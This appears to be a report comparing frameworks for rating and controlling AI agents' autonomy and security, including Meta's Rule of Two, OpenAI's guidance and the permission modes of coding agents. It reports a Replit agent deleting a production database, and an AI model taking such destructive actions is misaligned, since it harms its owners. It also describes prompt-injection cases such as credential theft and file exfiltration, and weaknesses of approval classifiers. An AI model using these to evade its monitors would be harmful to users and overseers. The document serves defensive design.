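Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the refund agent, because paying ordinary refunds is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. It could apply if the shop also had the agent assess customers' creditworthiness, even if a person approved every decision.

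### The refund agent's actions

The Five Eyes method produces a separate result for each thing the refund agent does. A shop might apply it as follows, taking likelihood to mean the chance of harm.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood | Reversible? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low for one order, higher for the whole database | Moderate, because an email could redirect the agent | The lookup changes nothing, but the shop can't take back leaked data | None, if the agent can see only the sender's orders |
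| Pay a refund of up to $200 | Low once, moderate if repeated | High, because anyone can send a claim | Only if the shop can recover the money | Several agents |
| Pay a larger refund | High for a small shop | High, for the same reason | Only if the shop can recover the money | Several agents and a person |
| Email a customer | Usually low | Moderate | No | None for a standard confirmation, a person for anything unusual |

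The shop currently falls short of this because nobody checks the small refunds, and a person checks the large ones without another agent having agreed to them first. The first gap matters more. A second agent would be more likely to catch the fifty fraudulent refunds if it saw the day's total and the warehouse's records as well as each claim.

Another assessor could treat emails differently, because the agencies list sending data out of the network as an example of an action that needs a person's approval, and every email to a customer does that. The shop could reasonably decide that the agencies meant large data transfers and not a note confirming a refund, but the text is unclear on this.

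Before anyone fills in the table, assessors could have a more basic disagreement about whether the task is low-risk and non-sensitive. A strict assessor could conclude that it is neither, because the agent handles customers' addresses and pays out money. The shop should then let the agent draft replies and leave payments to staff. A lenient assessor could accept the $200 limit as proof that the task is low-risk. Two shops following the same guidance would then differ on whether the agent can pay refunds.

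The method accounts for changes that may not affect an agent's autonomy level. If the shop raised the limit from $200 to $5,000, the agent could make a $4,900 payment that previously needed a person, and the shop would have to rate the impact again. If the shop gave the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, the table would need another row. In both cases, somebody has to notice the change and update the assessment.

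## Rules based on access instead of autonomy: Meta and OpenAI

The Five Eyes agencies want a company to rate every action an agent can take. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs only three yes-or-no answers about the agent's access. Unless someone supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- Untrusted input: it can process untrustworthy content, such as strangers' emails or web pages.
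- Sensitive access: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- Outside effects: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts when the model gets a fresh context window, with none of the earlier text in it. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta does not define "change state", but *ROPE* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, defines a state-changing tool as one that alters the world outside the agent's context or sends data out of it, for example by making payments, granting access or deleting emails. It classes all other tools as read-only.

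### Breaking the path from message to harm

Meta's rule builds on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, in which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta added the ability to change state, so its rule also covers an attacker who wants the agent to make a payment or delete something.

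Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that manages a person's inbox. A spam email contains hidden instructions for the agent to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the instructions don't reach the model, the model can't read the inbox, or the agent can't send the contents out.

| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | Where the attack stops | Another of Meta's examples |
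|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads emails only from trusted senders | The hidden text never reaches the model | A coding agent with access to live systems, which reads only material from vetted authors |
| Sensitive access | Runs in a test environment without the real inbox | The model may obey, but has nothing worth stealing | A research agent that browses the web in a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts |
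| Outside effects | Emails only trusted recipients, or waits for a person to check each draft | The private text never leaves | A travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every booking |

The main advantage of these changes over filters is that none of them depends on the model recognising an attack. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a test of 12 published defences by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

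Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. That could take a long time. OpenAI shares David C's doubt that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, according to VentureBeat.

An agent can sometimes use all three properties in one session, as long as it never has all three at once. Meta gives the example of an agent that researches something on the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the model may still be following instructions from a web page it read earlier.

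Starting a new session is safe only if no hostile text carries over. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that malicious instructions can stay in an agent's memory and reappear later. If an agent reads strangers' emails in one session, the company should therefore treat its notes from that session as untrusted input to the next.

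### Two ways to redesign the refund agent

The refund agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, it can reach order records and the payment system, and it pays refunds and sends emails. Staff supervise only the refunds above $200, so the small refunds and the emails break the rule.

With no access to the orders or the payment system, the agent couldn't pay refunds. Its sensitive access therefore has to stay, which leaves two possible redesigns.

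The shop could restrict outside effects by having an employee approve every refund and email. With 100 small refunds a day, a minute per check and an employee paid $25 an hour, the refund checks would cost about $42 a day. They would pay for themselves if they stopped one $9,950 fraud like the earlier one about every eight months. Customers would also have to wait until someone was at work.

Meta's wording may allow the shop to automate some of the checks. Software could release a refund once the warehouse had logged the return, leaving employees to check only the other claims. But Meta does not specify what makes a means of validation "reliable", so the shop would have to decide. It would still need a solution for the emails.

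Alternatively, the shop could remove untrusted input by replacing the inbox with a web form. A logged-in customer would choose an order and a reason from fixed lists, with no box for free text. Customers could also hide instructions in delivery notes and gift messages, so the shop would have to keep those out of the order records that the agent reads.

The form would handle ordinary claims quickly, but it would not suit a customer whose kettle arrived with the wrong lid. If 20 of the 100 daily claims didn't fit the form and each took an employee five minutes, the shop would spend as much time on them as on approving every refund. The input would also be so limited that ordinary software could probably process the form without a language model.

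The form also wouldn't stop people from lying. Someone with fifty accounts could select "never arrived" fifty times and collect the same $9,950 without injecting any instructions. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between requests, describes another attack in which the attacker supplies only a value, such as the bank account for a transfer, and the agent uses it while carrying out its intended plan. The shop should therefore send refunds only to the original payment card and keep a daily limit on the total.

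### Pairs that can still do harm

Willison praised the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without sensitive access may change things and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tightly sealed sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

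Ayzenberg's reply resolves the objection, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "sensitive". If an action could do serious harm, the system it affects must count as sensitive. A single tool that can take that action, such as the refund agent's payment tool, therefore gives an agent both sensitive access and outside effects. For harmful actions, the rule then means keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools unless someone supervises. Counting the three properties is more useful for data leaks, where one tool may read the data and another send it.

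An agent that has sensitive access and can affect outside systems can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes this to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. An agent that read only its owner's instructions would satisfy Meta's rule but could still make the same mistake.

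Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege instead of replacing it. Least privilege would have been more relevant to Replit's agent, since a development task rarely requires permission to change a live database.

Combining untrusted input with sensitive access can also cause harm, because the agent may mislead the person it reports to. A hidden instruction could make the refund agent tell an employee that the warehouse had confirmed a return. The employee would need to see the warehouse's own record to find out that this was false. Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning blindly.

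The Frontier Model Forum presents a ban on combining all three trifecta properties as one option for higher-risk uses, and advises deployers to weigh the loss of usability. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background agents, for which approval requests would be disruptive or ineffective. It planned to research whether other agents could supervise them.

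Meta's personal agent, Muse, now has such a supervisor. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, a second agent called Sentinel monitors the main agent's dealings with the outside world, while the main agent runs on an isolated machine and uses substitute credentials instead of the user's real passwords. In tests before the launch, prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails. When that happens, the isolation and substitute credentials limit what the attack can reach.

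### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, sets out five principles instead of counting properties or assigning levels.

| Principle | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Treat agents as identifiable actors | Distinguish the agent from the responsible person or organisation, the software environment and the task |
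| Limit authority to the task | Restrict access, capabilities and the environment, with stronger controls as potential impact increases |
| Assume context is untrusted | Prevent retrieved content from authorising consequential actions by itself |
| Enforce boundaries and observe actions | Keep limits effective when the agent is mistaken or misaligned, and make its actions auditable |
| Deploy with a plan | Consider where the agent runs and what it can access |

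OpenAI is stricter than Meta about input. Under Meta's rule, a developer who screens out untrusted content can let the agent change live systems on its own. Developers following OpenAI's guide would still assume that harmful text might get through, and would limit what the agent could do if it did. Enforcing those limits also protects against the agent's own mistakes.

OpenAI starts its assessment of potential impact with everything the agent can access, everything it can do and everywhere it can send data. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with the company's controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

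The last measure is especially useful for the refund agent. Each refund is limited to $200, but there is no independent check between refunds, so the agent's maximum effect is the total it can pay out before anyone notices. For the fifty fraudulent emails, that is $9,950. If the payment system enforced a daily limit of $1,000 and an employee had to approve anything beyond it, the maximum would fall to $1,000 a day.

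OpenAI recommends moving from general restrictions to specific boundaries as the potential impact rises. It treats changing live systems, moving sensitive data and taking material financial or external actions as consequential. For each boundary, a company should define an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover. Controls should be as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system itself should enforce a payment limit. A second model may review actions and recommend escalation, but it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

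OpenAI does not specify which controls a given amount of impact requires. Its checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, which would cover everything the refund agent does except reading. Yet in its main example, routine invoices go through without escalation. The checklist and the example are consistent if software can perform the check, for instance by confirming that an order exists and that the shop hasn't already refunded it.

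That example also shows why a spending limit is not enough. An invoice-processing agent might notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and try to renew it. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewing a contract is a new legal commitment and not part of the agent's task. Similarly, the refund agent might send $150 to a customer whose parcel came a day late. The payment would be within its limit, but the shop had never agreed to offer such compensation.

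### Yes-or-no properties compared with levels

Two assessors should agree more easily on Meta's properties than on an autonomy level. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) matches each property to settings in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software. Tool permissions determine which content the agent reads, access roles and where passwords are stored determine what it can reach, and network rules determine where it can send data. An auditor can inspect these settings without judging how much the agent decides for itself.

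Software can also enforce such a rule. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that removes dangerous combinations of permissions. In its example policy, an agent that can read a database may not also send external emails or make web requests, so the filter removes the external permission. That policy would remove the refund agent's email tool but leave its payment tool, unless the shop added a rule for payments.

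Untrusted input is harder to check than the other properties. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which looks for dangerous combinations of agents' add-on skills, can identify access to private data and external communication from the skills. But it treats exposure to untrusted content as part of how an attack arrives, which cannot be determined from the list of skills. Assessors could also disagree about which systems are sensitive, and Meta reports no test of whether assessors agree, like the one on AutoGen applications.

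Two assessors would almost certainly agree that the refund agent has all three properties, but knowing this doesn't help much in deciding how strong its controls should be. If the requests arrive by email, Meta's rule, like the Cloud Security Alliance's cap on payments, treats the agent that pays parking tickets the same as the one that pays million-dollar invoices. Both need at least supervision, and Meta doesn't specify whether the invoice agent needs two approvers or a lower limit.

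*AgentStripes* (2026), a model for rating how mature an agent's safeguards are, grades protection against untrusted content in more detail. Under a planned revision, only marking such content would score at most 1. A 2 would require approval for consequential actions, or a list of permitted actions that the company fixed before the agent read the content. A 3 would require a design in which untrusted content can't influence consequential actions at all. The refund agent would probably score no more than 1 today, and 2 if employees approved every refund and email. The shop would still have to decide how much protection it needs, because the score only describes how strong the protection is.

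Some important changes also don't affect Meta's properties. If the shop raised its refund limit from $200 to $5,000 or added a tool for changing delivery addresses, the agent would still have all three properties, but OpenAI's maximum completed effect would increase. Meta's rule does work well for an agent that summarises customer complaints alongside private sales figures. If an employee connected it to an email account, it would go from two properties to three and need supervision.

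Human approval can make the answers less clear, just as it can lower an autonomy level or a risk score. Meta counts its travel assistant as having only untrusted input and sensitive access because the user confirms every booking. A company that answers "no" for outside effects on this basis should record that the answer depends on those confirmations.

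## Agents whose autonomy the user sets: coding tools and OpenClaw

Meta's travel assistant satisfies the Rule of Two only while the user has to confirm each booking. In many coding agents, the user can switch such confirmations off with a keystroke. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before every command or work unattended with the same model, tools and files. Its autonomy level therefore depends on the current setting, which may change several times a day.

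### Six modes in one product

Claude Code has six permission modes, which set the actions the agent may take without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one allows. The last column shows roughly where each mode would fall on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale under Reavis's definitions.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Alliance level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | 1 |
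| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | 3 for files, 1 for the rest |
| Plan | Reads and explores, but edits nothing until the user approves a plan | 2 |
| Auto | Everything, unless a second model blocks it | 3 or 4 |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest | 3 |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | 4 |

Reavis's examples for Levels 1 and 2 nearly match Manual and plan mode. One product therefore covers four of the Alliance's six levels, and a user can switch between most of them without adding a tool or changing the model.

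The number of approval requests is a poor measure of an agent's freedom. In "don't ask" mode, an agent never requests approval, but it may be able to do little more than read files and run one test program. An agent in Manual mode can do anything the user agrees to, even though it requests approval constantly.

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions such as running code downloaded from the internet, deploying to live systems and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Reading files and editing the project don't need its review. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

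Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by typing "don't push" to stop the agent uploading its changes. The classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

Claude Code's default mode has changed quickly. When Anthropic launched auto mode in 2026, developers had to enable it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode then became the default on the individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still started in Manual. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Automated runs without a user still start in Manual, as do sessions at organisations with Anthropic's settings for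 US health data.

Users can easily raise Claude Code's autonomy by pressing Shift+Tab to cycle through the modes, and switching to auto needs no confirmation. When Claude Code asks to run a command in Manual mode, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so users see this offer when they are most likely to be tired of being asked.

Bypass mode takes more effort to turn on. The user has to enable it when starting the program and, the first time, accept a warning that they are responsible for what the agent does without checks. Even in this mode, a command that would delete the user's whole home folder needs approval, and Claude Code denies it if nobody answers within two minutes. A setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions" lets users turn off this check too.

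### Codex separates access from approval

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two settings where Claude Code has one list of modes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them as layers that work together. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. The two settings correspond closely to IMDA's action space and autonomy.

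| Combination | What Codex does without asking | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, ask on request | Reads files and answers questions | Edits, commands, network access |
| Project folder, ask on request | Reads, edits and runs commands in the folder | Edits elsewhere, network access |
| Project folder, ask about untrusted commands | Reads and edits files, runs commands it knows to be safe | Other commands |
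| Read-only, never ask | Reads files | Nothing, because it can't do anything else |
| Full access | Everything | Nothing |

As of mid-2026, the settings in the second row were Codex's default for folders under version control, where a developer can restore earlier versions of files. For other folders, Codex recommended read-only access. The default therefore depends partly on whether someone can undo the agent's edits. None of Claude Code's modes takes this into account by itself.

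The fourth row resembles the agent that reads files to diagnose faults. A company that looked only at the row's approval policy, "never", might treat it as the most dangerous setting. With full access, "never" means that only the agent's own training restrains it.

Codex always requires approval to use an outside service's tool if the tool is labelled destructive. This protection works only if whoever wrote the tool labelled it correctly.

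Codex users can also send approval requests to a reviewer agent. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the agent reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, so anything Codex does inside the sandbox goes ahead without review.

### What an organisation can lock

Companies can restrict both products, but setting a default isn't enough. If a company makes Manual the starting mode, its developers can still switch to auto mode unless the company removes it. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how administrators can send every machine settings that take precedence over the user's own. Administrators can use these to disable bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore any permission rules that users have written.

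Codex has the same distinction. OpenAI calls the first kind "admin defaults", which users can change during a session, and the second "requirements", which they can't. In a sample configuration, OpenAI permits only the "on request" policy and the two more restrictive sandbox modes, which rules out full access. An auditor can confirm this by reading a few lines.

Such a lock limits which modes staff can use, so a company could classify the agent by the highest mode they can reach. That classification would stay correct however often staff changed modes, but it would overstate the autonomy of most sessions. Controls chosen for the highest mode would also apply to a developer who approves every command.

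Locks set in Anthropic's web console do not apply to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs on Claude Code. Cowork sessions never fetch the console settings, so disabling bypass mode there does not affect them. For sessions on an employee's computer, the company has to install the settings on the computer itself. Sessions on Anthropic's servers have no such installed settings to read.

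### How people use the settings

The best evidence on what users choose comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February study whose figures Resilient Cyber reported. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the other agents they could see only individual tool calls, and they analysed a random sample of 998,481. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

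People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and intervening instead of approving each step.

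This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting weaken it as evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Others stopped the agent because they already had what they needed. Preventing harm was not among the main reasons. A user who often corrects an agent's approach may still miss a command that leaks a password, especially if the command takes only a second to run.

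Users also have little to watch in most turns, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, and a person is unlikely to follow all of a turn that long on screen.

At the time of the study, every new user started with manual approval, so the 40% had chosen to turn it off. Sessions now start in auto mode, so the figures can't show what new users do today. Turning off manual approval also isn't equivalent to using auto mode, which includes a classifier.

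Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls from other companies' agents, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does every time it handles a complaint. The average is low partly because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and a programmer can usually restore an edited file. Agents that make many small edits also count more heavily in a sample of calls than agents that make one large payment.

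A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows, so complex tasks received the least oversight, even though their mistakes may be the hardest to spot.

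### What frequent acceptance does to a level

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the approval requests they see. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release.

The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. A user who refuses seven could have refused the harmful one and six others they disliked, or could have refused seven harmless ones and approved the harmful one. Judging users' care requires knowing what share of harmful requests they stop, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published. A company could estimate that share by planting harmful requests, as the shop could do with its $250 refunds.

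*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if users approve actions without reading them, the agent's real level is higher than its configured one. Claude Code in Manual mode counts as Level 1 on the Alliance's scale. If its user clicks "yes" to everything, it works as freely as a Level 4 agent, but without the anomaly detection and kill switch that Level 4 requires. The company would have chosen light controls because it expected the user to pay attention.

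Users also change how much autonomy an agent has without changing its mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users had written a rule allowing every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Such a command can run any Python code, so it can do almost anything. The settings menu would still have shown that Codex asked before leaving the sandbox. One employee had set a rule allowing a command that starts Codex with no restrictions.

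Claude Code suspends broad rules of this kind when a session enters auto mode, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier. The rules stay in force in Manual mode, so an assessor would have to read each user's rules as well as check the mode.

### Replacing some of the requests

Anthropic and OpenAI both respond to approval fatigue by asking users for permission less often. One way is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask the user only when it needs to go outside it. Anthropic found that this cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox also works when the user isn't paying attention, since an agent without network access can't send a file to a stranger even if the user would have approved it.

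In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to copy cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic points out that a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes has little basis for blocking the theft, because the user supplied the instruction. Limits on the agent's network access and on which files it could read would have stopped it.

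Sandboxes also have weaknesses. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. A malicious file gave the agent an attacker's access key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed in allowing the upload, because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks whose key a request carries as well as its destination.

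The other way is automated review. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer method by itself for four of the seven, so the user hears about only three. A person who took five seconds over each of the 720 requests would spend an hour finding the seven to reject.

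Reviewers of this kind miss some dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions, the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

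OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of similar actions, but the cases were artificial, so the comparison is weak evidence of which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it would not stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions.

Automated review is an improvement only if it stops more dangerous actions than the user it replaces would have. A classifier that stops 83% of them is safer than a user who would have stopped half, but not safer than one who would have stopped 95%. Anthropic makes much the same comparison and says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

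This result is awkward for autonomy levels, because a tired user who switches from Manual to auto mode may well reduce the risk while moving the agent up two or three levels on the Alliance's scale. The agent could stay at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which allows the approver to be another AI. The cap of Level 1 to 2 on running code would forbid the switch, even for a user who had stopped reading the approval requests.

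Anthropic argues from its usage data that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result before they use it. The argument is much weaker for payments, because someone monitoring the agent may notice a payment too late to recover it.

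### OpenClaw and settings that start out open

Claude Code's users began with a restrictive product and loosened it, but OpenClaw's users have to tighten a permissive one. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run themselves and talk to through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. It can compile research, answer customers or fix software. IMDA notes that it launched with limited security controls and that its settings are permissive by default.

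In May 2026, IMDA published a case study on using OpenClaw responsibly, drawing on experiments at GovTech, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Grab and Microsoft, among others. IMDA advises against running OpenClaw unmodified where it would handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against installing it on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than one that can do everything.

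Much of the advice concerns settings that a user could easily leave unchanged. IMDA tells organisations to restrict which messaging channels can reach the agent. If anyone in a company's Slack can message the agent, any of them can try to give it orders, including someone who has stolen a colleague's password.

The agent should also have its own identity and credentials, as IMDA recommends for every agent. An assistant that logs in as its owner can read whatever the owner can read, and if it misbehaves, the company has to lock the owner out to stop it. If the agent has a separate account, an administrator can limit it to one calendar and one shared folder, and later revoke that access without affecting the owner's.

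IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, including for OpenClaw's approvals, because the agent may "forget" an instruction. It also recommends testing the restrictions by having the agent attempt something forbidden. This takes a few minutes and would reveal a setting that looked active but wasn't.

Enforcement in software still fails if someone can change the software's settings. In 2026, a vulnerability in OpenClaw let attackers switch off its approval requests. An agent must therefore have no access to the settings that restrain it. Otherwise, whoever controls the agent could remove the restraints and then do damage.

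Both coding tools partly follow this rule. In its default sandbox, Codex can read the project's folder of Codex settings but not write to it. Claude Code protects its settings files and the startup files that run when a user opens a terminal, since a line added there could weaken the controls on the next session. Its classifier also blocks the agent from typing into its own window to change its mode and from launching a second agent with approvals switched off. But bypass mode, which runs without checks, lets the agent write to the protected files, so a session could leave behind settings that weaken the controls on later ones. This is a good reason to use bypass mode only in a sealed environment that the user discards afterward.

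Attackers can also reach the settings from outside. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files. Claude Code also ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn on auto or bypass mode, so a stranger's project can't raise the agent's autonomy when someone opens it.

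### Who is responsible for the level

Anthropic describes the autonomy seen in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". This is accurate, but it doesn't help a company decide whom to hold accountable. Three parties together set a coding agent's level of autonomy.

| Party | What it decides | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Which modes exist, the default, which actions always need approval | Which mode a user picks, what the user connects |
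| Organisation | Which modes stay available, fixed rules, the accounts and networks the agent can reach | How carefully staff read requests |
| User | The mode for each session, each approval, standing permissions | Whatever an administrator has locked |

Under OpenAI's guide for companies, the person or organisation that deployed an agent is responsible for the outcome. When a provider runs the agent's platform, the provider has to secure the service, while the customer decides who may use the agent, what it can access and when it needs approval. This division can work for a company with a security team, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no administrator to limit the agent's autonomy. Because the software is open source, they can also remove any limit its developers built in.

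Anthropic gives users more responsibility in Claude Code than in Cowork. In Claude Code's bypass warning, it asks users to accept that responsibility. For Cowork, it argues that office workers can't be expected to judge code, so administrators should set a boundary that nobody can approve an exception to. It is sensible to test any approval by whether the user can tell a safe request from a dangerous one. If they can't, their consent adds little, and someone who can should set the limit.

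Article 14 of the EU AI Act would likewise require providers to build oversight into high-risk systems, but it does not settle who is responsible when a deployer later turns that oversight off.

None of this guidance covers who should reassess an agent when the vendor changes a default. Suppose a company with an Enterprise plan assessed Claude Code while sessions still started in Manual, and recorded it as Level 1. After an update, its developers' sessions start in auto mode. Claude Code shows each developer a notice the first time, but the security team may never see it. The company's record would then be wrong even though no one there had decided to change the mode. An administrator could have prevented this by locking the mode beforehand, but would have had to anticipate the change.

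The guidance also doesn't specify which level a company should record. The company could record the level of the default mode, the highest mode staff can select, or the mode they use most. For one installation of Claude Code, these might be Level 3, Level 4 and Level 1. The guidance doesn't assign responsibility for choices within the permitted range either. For example, if a company allows auto mode and an employee uses it on a live database, the employee has followed the policy and the administrator never saw the task.

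### The refund agent without its limit

The refund agent has only one autonomy setting, its $200 limit. Suppose that during the December rush, an employee gets tired of approving $250 refunds and removes the limit. The agent now pays refunds of any size without approval.

| Scheme | With the $200 limit | With no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L5 |
| AWS | Scope 3 or 4 | Scope 3 or 4 |
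| Alliance levels | Level 3 | Level 4, or still 3 if its few tools count as a boundary |
| IMDA | Human approves | Human observes |
| ExxonMobil | A3 or A4 | A4, which is above the agent's ceiling |
| Huang's grid | 6 | 9 |
| Alliance risk score | 24, Medium | 48, High |
| Meta's Rule of Two | All three properties | All three properties |

The risk score is based on the assumption that the assessor raises autonomy from 3 to 4 and impact from 2 to 3. The agent's AWS scope doesn't change because the agent was already paying some refunds on its own. Its classification under Meta's properties doesn't change because it already had all of them.

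Most of the schemes rate the agent differently after the change, but several ratings depend on whether a limit exists, not on its size. A limit of $1 million would leave the agent at L4 and Level 3, even though no refund would ever go to a person. If the shop's most expensive product is a $1,500 coffee machine, fifty fraudulent emails could cost the shop $75,000 with a $1 million limit or with none, compared with $9,950 before.

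Under the Alliance's rules, a Level 4 agent needs an executive's signature. Here an employee raised the agent to Level 4 in a few seconds, and the software could not detect that the change needed anyone's consent. The vendor could have made the software reject an empty field or a figure above some maximum. The owner could have restricted the settings page to managers, as administrators can with Claude Code. If neither had done so, the product allowed the employee's choice and no policy forbade it.

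The agent must not be able to open that page, or someone could email it instructions to clear the field. A $1,000 daily cap on refunds would also limit the damage, provided the payment provider enforced it under a login that neither the agent nor the customer service staff have.
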